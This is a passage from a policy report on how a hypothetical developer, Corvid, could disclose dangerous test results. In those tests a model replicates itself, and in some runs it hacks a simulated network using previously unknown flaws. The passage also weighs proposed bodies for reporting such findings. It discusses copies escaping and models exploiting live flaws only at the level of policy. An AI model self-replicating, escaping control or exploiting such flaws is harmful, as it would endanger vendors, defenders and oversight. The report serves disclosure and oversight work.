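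Corvid also gains little unless the other members reply with results for their own models. A member that didn't reply would stop receiving detailed results but would still get warnings, as under the milder rule in the sharing game.

Several events would change the dates:

- **A copy escapes.** Corvid then has an incident as well as a finding. If it has signed the EU code, it must report the breach within five days.
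- **The news leaks.** Corvid and the institute publish their statement at once, so they need a draft by day 2.
- **Corvid releases the model early.** The public statement comes out no later than the release.
- **Corvid plans to release the weights.** It should wait for the institute's repeat test. Unless a law or contract requires the wait, this depends on Corvid.

### A hacking finding with live software flaws

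Suppose that Corvid's model takes over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 runs, partly by exploiting three previously unknown flaws in real products. One flaw is in a commercial remote-access product, one is in a library that volunteers maintain, and one is in a component that twenty vendors have built into their own software.

| | Replication finding | Hacking finding with live flaws |
|---|---|---|
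| First outside recipient | The testing institute, on day 2 | Each vendor, on day 1 |
| Who can reduce the danger | Cloud companies, by watching for copies | Vendors, by patching, and users who install the patches |
| What rivals receive | Score and type of task | The same, with nothing that identifies the products |
| Legal cover | Weak for the score | Stronger for the flaws, equally weak for the score |
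| When the public learns | One date for the finding | One date for the capability and another for each flaw |

Corvid tells vendors first because they can remove part of the danger. It sends each vendor only the details of the flaw in its own product and the working exploit, labelled AMBER+STRICT with a caveat for the repair team. It asks CERT/CC to coordinate work on the shared component and on any flaw whose vendor doesn't answer. These steps have precedents in CERT/CC's work and in Anthropic's reports to open-source maintainers. An agency that breaks into foreign networks should get only the score and the test conditions.

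The repeat test is harder to arrange for hacking than for replication. If the institute runs Corvid's original tasks, the model may find the same flaws again, and the institute would then learn about them. The institute could join the embargo as another recipient of the exploits, or Corvid could remove the three products from the simulated network. Removing them limits who knows about the flaws but changes the test, so a lower score might only mean that the easiest ways to attack the network were gone.

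A reasonable compromise is to run the reduced version first and the original after the patches come out. Comparing the two scores would also show how far the model's success depended on those products. This order is an inference and has no known precedent. Corvid should also keep the original tasks from rivals until the patches are out, since a rival's model could find the same flaws.

The public still learns about the capability on day 30, but the statement should not name the products in the test network. If it did, outsiders could guess where the flaws are, as they tried to do after the cryptography warning. Each flaw has its own disclosure date under the usual deadlines.

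The volunteers may well miss their date, since open-source maintainers had resolved so few of Anthropic's reports by November. Corvid could write the patch itself or pay somebody to do it, which would help more than another reminder. Even after all three patches are out, the model can look for other flaws, so the institute's review on day 180 still applies.

### Which proposed body could run it

Three proposals from the autumn of 2026 could each supply part of this arrangement. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch by early 2027, has the most detailed design. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that work on a standards body was under way, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had called for a similar body in July.

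*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, lists four jobs planned for the authority. It would support outside tests of models before deployment, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors.

Corvid's test result was not an incident, so the reporting rules probably would not cover it. The authority might see such results if it ran tests itself, but its working group has not decided whether it should. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but some members of the working group think the Center lacks the resources to keep up. If the authority took on the testing, it could provide outside checking, which the Forum has not described.

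李 reports that the working group does not expect to include Meta and many developers of open models in the first round of evaluations, though its standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Leaving these developers out would be a serious omission for replication findings, many of which concern open-weight models.

The authority would also lack a supervisor. The companies modelled it on FINRA, the brokers' body, but FINRA works under the Securities and Exchange Commission, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. The three companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order stalled. Stan found no account of what enforcement powers the authority would have.

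A separate White House agreement includes more companies. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that in September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a commitment to independent audits and internal controls. Auditors could check whether a developer had passed on its findings, but because the commitment is only "morally binding", they may not have the power to demand the records.

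Singapore's proposed pilot would instead collect reports from people who use AI. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong suggested it on 28 October at an online leaders' meeting hosted by Finland and Norway. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) describes the pilot as modelled on international aviation, where experts study near misses as well as accidents. Wong argued that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, but that users also see serious failures.

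Under the proposal, governments, businesses and other users would report failures even if they caused no harm. Participating countries would first agree on incident categories and which details to record, then explore secure ways to exchange the reports. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) adds that participation would be voluntary and exchanges should respect security and commercial sensitivities.

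The pilot would therefore cover events before any harm occurs, but a near miss still requires something to go wrong. Corvid's model did what its testers asked, so its result would fit only if the countries added a category for test results. They could do that easily, because they haven't agreed on any categories yet. Finland and Norway promised expert talks but set no timetable and did not say the pilot would go ahead.

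At a closed-door meeting in Singapore earlier in October, governments also directly asked Anthropic and OpenAI for faster reports when someone uses AI to carry out a cyberattack, according to Ng (2026), in *Singapore International Cyber Week*. That request, too, was about attacks that had already happened.

The Paris Call, which governments and companies signed on 9 November, comes closest to covering Corvid's result. Its text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), recognises the value of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, AI control incidents and "other material precursor signals of serious harm". A completed replication test could be such a signal. Companies could alert governments or one another, and governments could alert other governments. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations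 in a standard format and to create a public repository, which would suit Corvid's statement on day 30.

The declaration sets no deadline for the alerts, names no office to receive them, and commits the signatories only to exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA criticized the declaration as too weak. Government.nl lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft but not Google, Meta, xAI, the United States or China. The declaration remains open to new signatories, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*.

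As currently planned, none of these bodies could handle Corvid's finding from start to finish. The quickest improvement would probably be for the Paris signatories to define a precursor signal. They could define it to include any completed replication test and any test in which a model exploits an unknown flaw, and ask for an alert to a government institute within two days. The Standards Authority could then accredit the outside evaluators who check the results.

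### A cartel of secrets, or defenders left unprepared

A body run by the largest developers could become a secretive cartel. Its founders would write the standards, decide which models need testing and accredit the auditors. If they also exchanged findings through it, they would know about one another's unreleased models. They could hide embarrassing results from the public, agree to slow their releases or set requirements that smaller competitors cannot afford to meet. 李 reports that some people in the industry fear a new barrier to entry, especially for open-source developers.

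Dividing the work would answer much of this objection. In Corvid's case, a government institute holds the full technical finding and enforces the dates, while rivals receive only the score and a general description of the test. The public learns the score within 45 days, whatever the companies prefer. The institute could also publish how many findings it received, so outsiders would notice if developers stopped reporting. Without an arrangement, a developer can often keep an alarming result to itself, so blocking the new body might not make the industry more open.

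Stopping the founders from setting standards that favour them is harder. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator under White House control. That would help if the founders controlled neither the funding nor the appointments. But independent experts may be hard to find. One reported candidate for scientific adviser, Paul Christiano, advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation but also sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The objection remains strong against the authority as planned, which has three founding companies and no supervisor. Until it has one, it should set testing standards but not hold unreleased findings.

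A short list of recipients could also leave defenders unprepared. A hospital or water company would hear nothing about Corvid's result for 30 days. That delay would take up a quarter of defenders' preparation time if attackers could get a comparable model after four months, or about a seventh if it took them seven months. The delay would do much more harm if an attacker already had such a model, because it would then keep the news only from defenders.

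However, most defenders could do little with the details that stay private. Because the agencies write their advice before day 30, the hospital would get the news and instructions together. Many organisations had no such instructions after the cryptography warning. The institute could also give the score to more recipients early, since a leaked score does far less harm than a leaked exploit. If the institute found evidence that attackers had a similar model, it should publish at once.

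Earlier warning would not help defenders who lack the staff to act on it. The volunteers who maintain open-source software would probably gain more from paid help than from hearing about Corvid's result 30 days sooner.
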